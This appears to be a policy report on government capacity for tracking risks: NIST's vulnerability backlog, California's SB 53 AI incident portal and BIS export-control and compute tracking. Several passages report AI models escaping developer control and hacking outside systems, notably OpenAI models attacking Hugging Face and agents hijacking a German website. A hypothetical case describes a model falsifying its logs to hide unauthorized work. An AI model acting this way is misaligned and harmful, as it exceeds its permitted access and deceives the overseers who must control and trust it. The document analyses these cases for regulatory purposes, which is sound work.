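In 2025, about 6,000 more flaws arrived than NIST enriched. The backlog was 27,000 at the end of that year, so roughly 21,000 must have built up in 2024, when NIST first had no contract and then had a team still in training. The lapsed contract and lost funding therefore probably caused about three-quarters of the backlog at the end of 2025. Federal purchasing rules contributed by disqualifying the old contractor, but NIST had 19 months' warning.

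The NVD's software made the backlog worse. CISA began enriching CVEs itself in May 2024, and NIST could have used the results, but the NVD's system couldn't record who had supplied a piece of information, so CISA's work would have looked like NIST's. NIST did not finish fixing this until March 2025. By the end of that year, the two agencies, which used the same contractor, had duplicated each other's work at least 21,000 times. Better software would have saved the analysts most of their work only until December 2024, when CISA stopped supplying product names because it too had found that they took too long.

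Earlier in the process, a legacy system at MITRE gives many CVE records the wrong publication date. *MITRE Acknowledges Inaccurate Publication Timestamps in 87% of Its Recent CVE Records* (Gooding, 2026) reports that MITRE plans to retire the system in 2027. The wrong dates make it harder to measure how quickly attackers exploit new flaws, but they do not explain why NIST's analysts fell behind.

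Since 2025, the main limit on how many entries NIST can process has been its analysts' time. Either more analysts or a faster way of naming products would have let it process more. At the volumes of late 2026, NIST would have to nearly triple the team to keep up through hiring alone, so automation is the more realistic solution.

It is also unclear how much NIST wants to run the database. Jon Boyens, a NIST official, told an advisory board that running it was "very costly and outside of our bailiwick", Cybersecurity Dive reports. No law specifies how quickly NIST must process a flaw, and NIST had no strategic plan for the NVD when the inspector general asked for one.

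### What carries over to AI incidents

An agency that collects AI incident reports could avoid some of NIST's problems by designing its reporting form well. The NVD's analysts spend most of their time on product names because submitters don't write them in a usable form. An AI incident report has the same problem if it names only a chatbot, since the company may have changed the underlying model several times that year. The agency could make companies choose the exact model version from a list and name the tools the model was using. Its database should also record who supplied each piece of information, so that analysts can reuse another agency's work.

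The agency should also decide, before a backlog forms, which reports it will read first. NIST took more than two years to adopt its new policy, and during that time users could not easily tell whether a given flaw would ever get attention. The agency also should not plan only for the expected number of reports. FIRST forecasts the number of vulnerability reports every year using decades of data, and it was still wrong by almost half in 2026.

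In other ways, AI incidents are very different from software vulnerabilities. The serious ones that companies have disclosed so far are few enough to list by hand, so an agency is unlikely to face 100,000 reports soon, unless it invites the public to file them or AI agents start filing them automatically.

Each report will take far longer to analyze, though. NIST spent about $200,000 on 21,000 pieces of duplicated work, or roughly $10 each, which pays for only minutes of an analyst's time. The outside investigation of OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face took three researchers six days. At 18 person-days per incident, an agency with ten investigators could handle about 120 a year, so a few hundred reports could overwhelm it as thoroughly as 100,000 flaws overwhelmed NIST.

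AI incidents are also much harder to standardize than software vulnerabilities. Two people with the same version of a program can usually reproduce the same flaw and use its CVE number to confirm that they are describing the same one. An AI agent may behave differently each time, and its developer may be the only one with the logs. There is no agreed severity scale for AI incidents, and no agreed way to decide when two reports describe the same failure. The NVD's analysts can work from public information, while an AI incident investigator often has to ask the company for evidence and may need a legal right to get it.

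## California's portal for AI incident reports

Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required companies that train the largest AI models to report serious incidents to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which coordinates the state's response to disasters. Cal OES set up an online portal for the reports. But SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report its models' attack on Hugging Face in July 2026.

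### What companies have to report

SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations, ten times the EU's threshold for extra duties. A model below that figure falls outside the law however capable it is. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), any of these counts as a "critical safety incident":

- Someone steals, changes or gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, and a person dies or is injured as a result.
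- A "catastrophic risk" comes true and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke this behavior don't count.

A catastrophic risk is a risk that, in a single incident, a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as theft without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

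The section on reporting, which the legal website Counsel Stack reproduces, gives a developer 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to Cal OES. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must notify an authority suited to the incident, such as the police, within 24 hours. The wording leaves some doubt about whether the developer must also report to Cal OES.

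Members of the public can also file reports. Cal OES has to review the ones from developers, while reviewing the public's is optional.

Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also send Cal OES summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses. They are one of the few ways the state can learn about models that a company hasn't released.

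The incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. Starting in January 2027, Cal OES must send the legislature and the governor a yearly report with anonymized totals. CalMatters points out that the public therefore won't learn which models were involved. Fines can reach $1 million per violation.

### The portal and its staff

The portal belongs to a unit of Cal OES that normally deals with cyberattacks. The unit's web page, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, links to a form for reporting incidents and submitting summaries of internal risk. The center is a sensible place to report a model that hacks because, according to Counsel Stack, it has its own team for responding to cyber incidents and by law includes representatives of the FBI, the US Department of Homeland Security and the state attorney general.

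The governor's budget for the fiscal year starting in July 2026 proposed two positions and $618,000 for the portal, according to the Senate Budget and Fiscal Review's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026). It also proposed three positions and $668,000 to help cities and counties plan for pets in evacuations. Cal OES would have 1,914 positions in total. The portal funding comes to $309,000 per position, not far below IFP's estimated cost of a technical employee, though some of it presumably pays for the portal itself. In March, the subcommittee's staff recommended leaving the decision open.

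The small number may partly reflect how the bill changed. In the version of July 2025, companies would have reported to the attorney general, whose department expected to need eight staff, including analysts and IT specialists, and about $2 million a year. The Assembly Committee on Appropriations (2025) noted that the department could not absorb the cost. The legislature then gave the reports to Cal OES, too late for the bill's cost estimates to include Cal OES's share. The attorney general's department, which enforces SB 53, kept its eight positions in the 2026 proposal, so California planned four times as many staff for it as for the office that reads the reports.

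In August 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom told the center to set up a program that uses AI to defend important networks and find flaws in them, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces new AI cyber defense program* (2026). The program could bring in engineers who can also interpret incident reports, or it could take up the time of the people who now read them.

Cal OES does not seem to have published how many reports it has received. The first yearly report may give a number.

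### One report from start to finish

Suppose a developer uses a new model internally to write code. On March 1, an engineer discovers that the model has been falsifying its activity logs to hide work it had no permission to do.

The company first has to decide whether this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. If its lawyers conclude it doesn't, Cal OES may never hear about it. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a critique from an advocacy group, points out that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and relies on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. SB 53 protects whistleblowers, so the engineer could report the incident.

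If the company decides the incident qualifies, it has until March 16 to file. The form must include the incident's date, the reasons it qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of the model. The law doesn't require the company to attach the logs, name the model's exact version or list the tools the model was using.

Cal OES must then review the report, but the law sets no deadline, does not describe what a review involves, and does not require the reviewer to know anything about AI. A reviewer who understands AI will want to see the original logs, but the reporting section gives Cal OES no power to demand them, interview the engineer, or test the model. The company may amend its report when it learns more but does not have to.

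The attorney general could presumably investigate if the report looked false or late. But that would be a legal inquiry into whether the company broke SB 53, and the company's lawyers would probably be careful about what they let its engineers say.

Cal OES may send the report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or another state agency, after "strongly" considering risks such as exposing trade secrets. It doesn't have to send the report to anyone. The FBI is easy to reach because it has a representative in the center. Engineers at the US testing center at NIST might be able to work out why the model falsified its logs, but the testing center is not on the list of members, so someone at Cal OES would have to think of calling it.

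SB 53's reporting rules don't let Cal OES order a company to fix a model or switch it off. A company that reports on time has complied with the rules, even if the model is still running. The law also creates no new liability for harm that a model causes, according to a press release on the California Senate website from Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill.

### The Hugging Face incident

Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* that the two OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face were still in internal testing. OpenAI itself disclosed the attack. The state said the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026) in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*.

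OpenAI had lost control of its models, but nobody is known to have died or been hurt, and no one has reported damage anywhere near $1 billion. That leaves the law's category for deception, which doesn't require an injury. The models had certainly got past OpenAI's controls, but this would count only if they had done so by deceiving OpenAI, and in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI could also have pointed to the exception for tests, though that covers only tests designed to provoke deception. A stricter official might have argued that the deception category applied, but the wording gave OpenAI a good defense.

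Wiener's press release had listed "loss of model control" among the incidents companies would have to report, without mentioning injuries. Anyone who relied on that summary would have expected the law to cover the attack.

The public found out about the breakout despite the gap because OpenAI disclosed it, but the other incidents that summer give less reason to think the gap did little harm. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts only after OpenAI had. Matias and Zhang (2026) say in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that companies quickly identified incidents that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed. Reuters linked OpenAI to a May incident in which AI agents hijacked a German website before the company had told the public about it. According to Mission Local, SB 53 did not cover these incidents either.

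A broader reporting duty would have given companies a reason to look for incidents, though it would not have made them report ones they hadn't noticed. Under such a duty, OpenAI might have had to tell the state about the German website two months before the attack on Hugging Face.

Gailmard and colleagues make a respectable case for requiring reports only of narrowly defined, very severe events and collecting the rest voluntarily. They argue that broad or vague duties can overwhelm an agency with poor reports. SB 53 roughly follows this design, but it mistakenly measures severity mostly by the harm done. A model that breaks into a company and hurts nobody has shown the same ability, and the same failure of containment, as one that breaks into a hospital and shuts down its ventilators.

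### What OpenAI asked for and what California has changed

In August OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen it. Constantin reports that the company wanted the law to cover models still in training or testing, and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents. OpenAI defined these incidents as conduct that could get past another organization's security controls and compromise its confidential information.

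The new definition matters more than the extension to unfinished models. If OpenAI had already released the two models and they had then hacked Hugging Face without hurting anyone, SB 53 would probably still not have applied. The word "could" is also useful because it would cover some near misses. But the proposal would leave out a model that escaped and attacked nobody, and it might leave out the hijacking of the German website if the agents reached no confidential information there.

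Newsom's spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated". The law requires the state's technology department to review the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" each year, starting by January 2027, and recommend whether to change them. The required review does not cover the definition that failed, that of a critical safety incident.

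In September Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new AI safety plans, reviving parts of a bill he had vetoed in 2024, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). He has also signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent organizations that assess AI models, and AB 1405, which creates a state register of AI auditors.

The resulting recommendations came out on November 18. They would expand incident reporting, require independent testing of companies' models during training as well as after release, and let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). Until the legislature acts on these proposals, a company whose model repeats the Hugging Face attack will probably still not have to tell Cal OES.

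### Advice on triage and verification

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, gives the most detailed advice on carrying out SB 53. It treats triage, or how the state sorts information about incidents, as one of the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years. NIST's experience with its vulnerability backlog supports making this choice early.

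SB 53 already contains a crude form of triage, because Cal OES must review developers' reports but can leave the public's reports unread. Prioritizing developers will usually be right, since they know more and file fewer reports. But it could fail when a victim notices an incident that the developer has missed. Hugging Face, for example, could have reported the attack on its systems only as a member of the public. A better rule might give any report from the victim of a suspected AI attack the same priority as developers' reports.

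The study describes SB 53 as a law that relies on companies to manage risks and disclose their evidence, while public bodies check their claims. It adds that California needs to get better at evaluating models and make sure that companies report enough about serious incidents. ARI criticizes the law for leaving out most of the checking. The two views are compatible if the study is read as describing what the law is meant to become. The July 2025 version of the bill would have required yearly audits from 2030, but the final law does not. SB 813 and AB 1405 could supply some auditors, and the November recommendations would require companies to use them.

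Cal OES does seem able to attract people who know the subject, since Michael Chen, who co-wrote the study, now works there.

### New York and Illinois

Two other states have passed similar laws. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and said it was based on California's law. CalMatters reported that New York planned to rewrite much of the act in 2026 to match California's wording. In mid-2026, Illinois passed a law based on the other two, according to KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026).

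New York gives companies 72 hours to report an incident, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. California usually allows 15 days, or 24 hours for emergencies. CSIS also found that New York's RAISE Act, unlike California's SB 53, does not protect whistleblowers. That may matter more than the shorter deadline, because an employee is often the only person who can tell the state that a company should have reported something. If New York copied California's definition of an incident along with the rest of its wording, it may also have copied the gap in that definition.

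*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, finds that all three states rely on transparency, published safety frameworks and incident reporting. It argues that this is the right place to start because AI changes faster than detailed rules can follow. That is a fair argument against telling companies exactly how to test a model. It works less well for incident reporting, which needs a detailed rule about what counts as an incident, and California's rule was out of date within seven months.

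Matias and Zhang, writing in response to New York's new regulation, want reporting to extend beyond frontier models. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that publicly available models running on local computers could power a worm (a program that spreads from one device to the next) that adapts its strategy as it spreads. California encourages but doesn't require developers to report incidents involving models below its threshold. Even a strict requirement would do little in cases like this, because the developer of a model that anyone can download usually can't see what people do with it. The state would have to depend on victims and researchers, whose reports Cal OES may leave unread.

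### Reports to the federal government

No federal agency has a general legal right to reports of AI incidents. Gailmard and colleagues noted in 2025 that Congress had not passed a bill requiring them. Federal agencies do collect reports about particular products, such as medical devices, and some of those products contain AI. SB 53 would let Cal OES accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting rule in place of its own, but no obvious equivalent exists yet.

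The closest equivalent is a rule on cyber incidents. A 2022 law required the cybersecurity agency CISA to write a rule making operators of critical infrastructure report serious incidents within 72 hours. CISA proposed the rule in 2024, missed its October 2025 deadline for finishing it, and moved the date to May 2026. Under the proposal, the victim of an attack must report it. Hugging Face might have had to report if it counted as critical infrastructure, but OpenAI would not have had to report what its models did to someone else.

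CISA may also have fewer people to read such reports. The president's budget for fiscal year 2027 would cut the agency's funding by about $707 million, or roughly 30 percent, according to California's governor.

### Definition, staff or old computers

Cal OES manages California's 911 network, a legacy system that uses technology from the 1980s and that disasters can overload. In 2019 Cal OES expected to replace it by 2022 for $132 million over five years. It has since spent $456.6 million. It paused the work in late 2024 after some of the first 23 dispatch centers lost or misrouted calls, and now plans to finish in 2030.

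None of this affected the AI portal, a new web form that doesn't use the 911 network. The two don't compete much for money either, because a monthly charge on telephone lines pays for 911, while the state's general fund would pay for the portal. But the 911 project shows that Cal OES can struggle with a large IT contract, which could matter if the portal grows into a database that other agencies search.

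Cal OES's *2025 Leadership Accountability Report* (2025) lists only one risk to the agency, staffing. Nearly 38 percent of the agency's workforce is 50 or older, and it expects more people to leave. The report's omission of computer problems is weak evidence that the agency's computers are fine, because the report also omits the 911 network and so clearly doesn't list every problem.

Legal authority was the limiting factor in the incidents of 2026, and nothing suggests that the portal failed. With a broader definition alone, Cal OES would have received a report of the Hugging Face attack.

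Staffing would probably be the next constraint. Newsom's office counts dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped tests and exploited flaws in outside systems. If a new definition brought in 40 incidents a year, and each took 18 person-days to investigate, as the Hugging Face attack did, Cal OES would need more than three full-time investigators. Two could handle about 24 a year. They could investigate only the worst cases and just read the reports on the rest, but they would still need companies to show them the logs.

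## Tracking AI chips at the Bureau of Industry and Security

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which licenses US exports of "dual-use" goods (those with both civilian and military uses), depends on software from the 2000s. Since October 2022 it has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. BIS already keeps records of license applications, investigates smugglers and visits foreign buyers, so a US compute audit would probably start there.

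### How a license application moves

Suppose an American company wants to ship servers with 1,000 AI chips to a Malaysian firm's data center. Since November 2026 it has needed a license, and the application goes through these steps:

1. The company applies through SNAP-R, an online portal from 2006.
2. BIS's licensing officers work on the application in CUESS, an unclassified internal system. Enforcement staff compare the buyer and everyone else in the deal with watch lists and intelligence.
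3. CUESS sends the application to USXPORTS, a classified system that belongs to the Defense Department. There the Defense, State and Energy Departments each recommend approving it, denying it or returning it to the company.
4. If the departments disagree, a committee of agencies takes up the case. A department that loses can appeal to two higher bodies and finally to the president.
5. BIS records the decision and may attach conditions, for example that the buyer can't resell the servers. After they arrive, a BIS officer may visit the data center.

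In fiscal year 2023 BIS processed 38,398 applications, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS FY2025 Congressional Budget Submission* (2024). It approved 85.5 percent, returned 13 percent and denied 1.5 percent. Only 614 cases went to the committee. Applications took an average of 38 days, which had doubled to 76 by early 2025.

The departments that review applications often can't see everything BIS knows about a buyer. GAO's *Export Controls* (2025) explains that BIS writes reports on how trustworthy foreign buyers are but stores them on a classified SharePoint site instead of in USXPORTS. Only a limited number of people at the Defense and Energy Departments can open the site. Energy officials told GAO that they don't always know a report exists, so they may not look for it.

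Some reviewers got around this by recommending denial of an application just to start a formal dispute, because all the departments get more information once a dispute begins. A reviewer who only wanted to read a report could add weeks to the wait and take up a committee's time.

Replacing CUESS alone would not fix this, because an unclassified system can't hold classified reports. Defense officials said USXPORTS was supposed to be the official database for every agency, but BIS uses it only to pass applications along. BIS suggested letting documents move from CUESS into USXPORTS, or building a classified portal for all reviewers. The Defense Department would decide whether to add any new functions to USXPORTS.

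Other disputes did not involve computers. Defense officials said BIS had removed agreed conditions from seven licenses without asking. BIS acknowledged doing so for five and said the conditions were redundant or did not apply. The Defense Department discovered the changes only when it looked up old licenses while reviewing new ones.

### The systems from 2006 and 2008

In its 2024 submission, BIS asked for money to start replacing the SNAP-R application portal and IMS-R, the 2008 system its agents use to manage investigations. It had moved both to the cloud and patched them several times, but wrote that they were "buckling" under the workload and had significant security weaknesses. BIS said applications had grown by over 250 percent since 2006, but by its own figures the increase was 157 percent, from 14,966 in 2006 to 38,398 in 2023.

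Some of the work is slow because software doesn't connect the records. To screen an application, someone has to add codes that link each company in the deal to the enforcement watch list, the reports on buyers and the intelligence files. BIS asked for contractors to help with this because new rules on China, Russia and firearms had increased the number of applications.

After the chip controls of October 2022, the think tank CSIS interviewed current and former BIS staff. Its *Improved Export Controls Enforcement Technology Needed for U.S. National Security* reports that the main trade databases crashed routinely and that analysts worked mostly with Google searches and Excel. The Foundation for American Innovation, another think tank, later described much the same problems. It also cited a congressional report that BIS had one Mandarin speaker, and said it had since gained a second. These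 descriptions are a few years old, and BIS has made small improvements since.

Scattered records can hide a smuggling network. For example, three companies that share a phone number might appear in separate systems, one in a license application in CUESS, another in a report on the SharePoint site, and the third in an investigation in IMS-R. An analyst who searched for each company by name would see nothing odd. Software that compared every phone number, address and director across the three systems would find the connection in seconds. CSIS gives a similar example of a supposed tractor manufacturer in Eastern Europe with the same phone number as a supplier of engines to the Russian military.

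Even perfect license records would miss most smuggling, because smugglers generally don't apply for licenses. They may buy through a company in a country where no license is required, or lie about where the goods are going. Exports under a BIS license made up only 0.4 percent of US exports by value in fiscal 2023. To find smuggling among the rest, analysts need shipping declarations from the customs and census agencies, as well as commercial data on who owns which company.

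BIS used the same portal in 2023, when an application took 38 days, and in early 2025, when it took 76, so something other than the old software must have caused the increase. Better software might have shortened the wait in both years.

### More leads than agents

GAO found that BIS's licensing arm had 217 funded positions in fiscal 2013 and 218 in fiscal 2024. License applications rose by 53 percent between 2013 and 2023, from about 114 to 174 per position. BIS's budget roughly doubled between fiscal 2013 and 2024, but more than half of the new positions went to an office that deals with threats to American communications technology, such as Chinese software in cars.

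BIS last made a long-term staffing plan in 2016. Its budget requests stopped mentioning the plan after 2017, and officials couldn't tell GAO whether anyone had used it, because the employees who worked on it had left. BIS now decides each year how many people to ask for. When GAO asked for the analysis behind a 2024 staffing estimate, BIS did not provide the model it had used. About 9 percent of its positions were vacant in 2024, so its staffing shortage came mainly from having too few funded positions, not from failing to fill them.

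The shortage is worst in enforcement. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Budget Estimates, Fiscal Year 2026 President's Budget Request* reports that each field agent handles an average of 23 cases, while agents at the FBI and Homeland Security who do similar work handle 6 to 10. BIS had 12 officers overseas to check on buyers. One covered all of Southeast Asia and Australia, according to *The $122 Million That Can Protect America's Technological Edge* (Dorsey, 2025), a commentary from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank.

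Southeast Asia is a major smuggling route for AI chips. *FY27 BIS Budget* (Kessler, 2026), testimony by the head of BIS, describes an indictment of three people over a multibillion-dollar scheme to divert servers with advanced chips through the region. *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement* (Peters, 2026) points to other chip-smuggling indictments in Texas and Florida. By July 2026 BIS had 25 enforcement officials abroad, so one person may no longer have to cover all of Southeast Asia.

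Better software would make the shortage of agents more obvious. CSIS estimates that modern tools could make analysts 5 to 10 times as productive, based on similar projects at other agencies. But it found that analysts were already identifying more suspicious companies than agents could inspect, even with poor tools, so it recommended 48 more enforcement positions along with the new technology.

According to BIS, its roughly 150 criminal investigators have an average of 23 cases each. It wanted to hire 193 more, which would cut the average to about 10. If new software then doubled the number of cases worth investigating, the average would rise to about 20, nearly as high as before the hiring.

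### What the money would buy

| Proposal | Total | Identified for new systems | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2025 request | $223 million | $3.5 million | Congress kept funding at $191 million |
| Fiscal 2026 request | $303 million | None | Congress approved $235 million |
| Fiscal 2027 request | $450 million | None in Kessler's testimony | With Congress as of July 2026 |
| BIS IT Modernization Act | $25 million a year | All of it | Approved by a House committee in April 2026 |

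GAO's figure of $3.5 million for 2025 covers the whole bureau. Of this, $1.6 million was for the licensing arm to hire one program manager and contractors to begin the design. In the same document, BIS proposed cutting $2.5 million from the licensing arm's other IT and telecommunications work. That would have left the arm with about $0.8 million less for technology in the year it was supposed to start replacing its main systems. Congress then kept BIS's funding flat.

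BIS requested $112 million more for 2026 than its previous budget, with $106 million of the increase for agents and overseas officers and $6 million for engineers who help them build cases. Export Compliance Daily's *House Funding Bill Backs Big Budget Boost for BIS* (2025) reports that House appropriators backed the full request. The final budget was $235 million, according to the trade lawyer Olga Torres (2026).

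For 2027 the administration asked for another $215 million on top of that. Kessler's testimony accounts for about $211 million of it:

- $179 million for enforcement, which would grow from 299 to 669 positions
- $11.7 million for 38 engineers and technical experts in the licensing arm
- $20 million for investigations that can lead to tariffs

That leaves about $4 million for everything else. Some of the enforcement money may go to software, since $179 million is more than $480,000 per new position and Peters lists "advanced analytics" among his priorities. Torres gives a lower enforcement total than Kessler, $255 million instead of $301 million, so the two may be dividing shared costs differently. The law firm Sheppard Mullin's *More Guards, No Guides* also concludes that the increase is almost entirely for enforcement.

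Commerce Secretary Lutnick told Congress that the new agents would pay for themselves through fines, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026). In fiscal 2025 the enforcement arm cost $87 million and brought in $278 million in penalties, forfeitures and restitution. But some of the largest recent penalties came from established companies, such as $252 million from Applied Materials over chipmaking equipment. A shell company that smuggles chips may have no money left to pay a fine when agents find it.

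Lawmakers have proposed separate funding for the systems. A 2024 version of the BIS IT Modernization Act lapsed, and CyberScoop reports that a Democrat and a Republican reintroduced it in 2025. U.S. Congress' *BIS IT Modernization Act* (2025) would require BIS to replace its main systems with a single system that manages cases and analyzes trade data from outside suppliers. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 39 to 5, according to FastDemocracy's *BIS IT Modernization Act*.

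The bill would authorize $25 million a year through fiscal 2029, the same yearly amount CSIS recommended for technology, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money. The bill also doesn't provide for the extra agents that CSIS thought BIS would need. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) asked appropriators for both more officers and "long-overdue modernization" of the technology.

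A single system for everything is also risky, as the FBI found with the Virtual Case File. BIS did better with a small system. In January 2025 it issued a rule on Chinese and Russian technology in cars, and by March it had opened a portal where companies could file the required declarations.

### From export licenses to a compute audit

An export license identifies a buyer and a quantity, but generally doesn't track each chip by serial number. If a Malaysian firm buys 1,000 chips under a license and resells 200 of them, the license record stays the same. Export licensing also doesn't cover chips that American companies install in the United States, where many of the largest AI data centers are. To audit compute, BIS would need a register that includes domestic chips and a law requiring owners to report sales, moves and losses.

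With such a register, an inspector could check a random sample of chips instead of every one. Suppose 5 percent of a data center's chips are missing. If the inspector picks 60 serial numbers at random from the register and asks to see those chips, the chance of finding at least one missing is 1 − 0.95<sup>60</sup>, or about 95 percent. Without the register, the inspector could only count machines and would have trouble telling whether the owner had borrowed some for the day.

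A trusted server can also help verify a chip's location by sending it a coded message and timing the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometers of the server. This could show that a chip is still near Kuala Lumpur and not in Beijing, but not who is using it. A slow reply is only weak evidence that the chip is far away, because network congestion can also cause delays.

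BIS already visits some buyers. It carried out 1,509 end-use checks in fiscal 2023, then a record, but these covered everything from chips to firearms. A visit abroad usually needs the host government's help, and getting that help in China was a problem for years, until BIS changed its policy in October 2022. If a government did not schedule a check within 60 days, BIS would start the process of adding the company to a public list of buyers it could not verify. After 120 days, it would move to put the company on the Entity List, which restricts its access to American goods. Without any new software, BIS got China's commerce ministry to schedule more checks by threatening to restrict trade, and it completed 116 there in fiscal 2023.

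### The November 2026 rule on remote access

A Chinese company that can rent advanced chips in another country doesn't need to smuggle them. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 requires exporters to get a license for advanced chips if they know the chips will go to a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design*, 2026).

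The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100 chip performs about 2,000 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so it counts as roughly 16,000 units. About 750 H100s would reach the threshold, far fewer than a company would use to train a frontier model.

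Suppose a data center in Malaysia has 10,000 H100s and rents 500 of them to Chinese customers. That comes to 8 million units, so the new rule on remote access doesn't apply. If the same customers rent another 300, the total rises to 12.8 million and the operator needs a license. Customs records would not show the change because no chip has moved, so BIS would have to learn about it from the operator, its billing records or an informant.

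The rule adds several kinds of work:

- BIS has to find out who ultimately owns each large customer, which is the kind of search that shell companies are designed to defeat.
- It has to decide when several data centers are so closely linked that their computing power counts together.
- It will receive applications for chip exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, which the rule added because of smuggling risks. Buyers with American parent companies are exempt, but the exporters have to file reports.
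- Data centers that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days to get a license, until February 17, 2027.

If an application still took 76 days, a data center would have had to apply by December 3, two weeks after the rule came out, to get its license in time. BIS did not estimate in its announcement how many will apply. An old portal could make a sudden increase in applications harder to handle, but judging ownership and use is more difficult, and BIS needs analysts and access to companies' records to do it.

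### Reports of large training runs

The executive order of October 2023 would have given the US government information on compute inside the country as well. To carry it out, BIS published a draft rule in September 2024 under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government survey industry for national defense. Companies would have had to report every three months if they were training a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, or planned to do so within six months. The same duty would have applied to clusters capable of 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second. BIS could then have asked about the companies' security measures and safety tests.

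BIS had not finalized the rule when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. It might have struggled to run the program even if the order had stood. It had asked for $5.6 million, mostly for contractors, and three new positions, and warned that without the money and positions it would be "unable to implement" the reporting duty. Congress did not increase BIS's budget that year. To revive the program, the government would need a new rule, people to read the reports, and clearance of the questions under the Paperwork Reduction Act.

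The threshold is a more basic problem. Engineers estimate the operations C needed for the main stage of training as

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) that the model uses at each step, and D is the number of tokens, or pieces of words, in the training data. A model with 500 billion such parameters and 20 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The company would not have to report it. With twice as much data, the total would be 1.2 × 10<sup>26</sup>, and the company would.

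In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. A reporting requirement at that threshold, which California's SB 53 also uses, would have missed these models even if BIS had excellent software and the companies reported honestly. Kaplan adds that public estimates of the models' training compute have typically been too high, so a regulator relying on them could have believed that its threshold was working.

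The government could lower the threshold to 10<sup>25</sup> operations, the level at which the EU imposes extra obligations. That would cover more of these models, but also more that are not dangerous, and the new threshold would become outdated. Kaplan says that better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in ability. If they cut the compute needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations today would take about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> in three years. A threshold based on what a model can do would stay useful for longer, but someone would have to test each model to apply it.

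Tracking chips would still be useful. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because companies also use it for experiments and for running finished models. The draft rule's threshold for clusters corresponds to about 100,000 chips that each perform 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. At full theoretical speed, such a cluster could perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations in under 12 days. Its owner could therefore be one of the most capable developers in the world while keeping its training runs below the reporting threshold. The government would learn from cluster reports which companies to watch, but not which of their models are dangerous.

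### Whether the problem is leadership

Some of BIS's troubles seem to come more from leadership and policy than from technology. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have set up worldwide licensing for AI chips. In May the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule, but it did not formally withdraw most of it until November 2026. For 18 months exporters could not be sure which parts still applied, and better computer systems could not have resolved that uncertainty.

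It is also unclear how much BIS controls its own policy. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the November rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. Other agencies often help shape export rules, but this is an odd way for an agency to announce its own rule. People who write rules but will not process the applications may pay less attention to whether BIS can handle the work.

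BIS could also fix part of the information problem without waiting for new software, by giving more reviewers at other departments access to the SharePoint site and telling them whenever it writes a report on a buyer. In June 2025, the Commerce Department accepted GAO's recommendation to improve access.

Leadership can't be the whole explanation, because the technology was poor under several administrations. CSIS blames decades of underinvestment, for which both Congress and BIS are responsible. A new director could not connect three separate databases just by ordering it, and an analyst with a spreadsheet would still miss the shared phone number. Leadership and technology are also hard to separate, because BIS's leaders requested far more money for agents than for systems. That choice is defensible as long as agents have more leads than they can follow.

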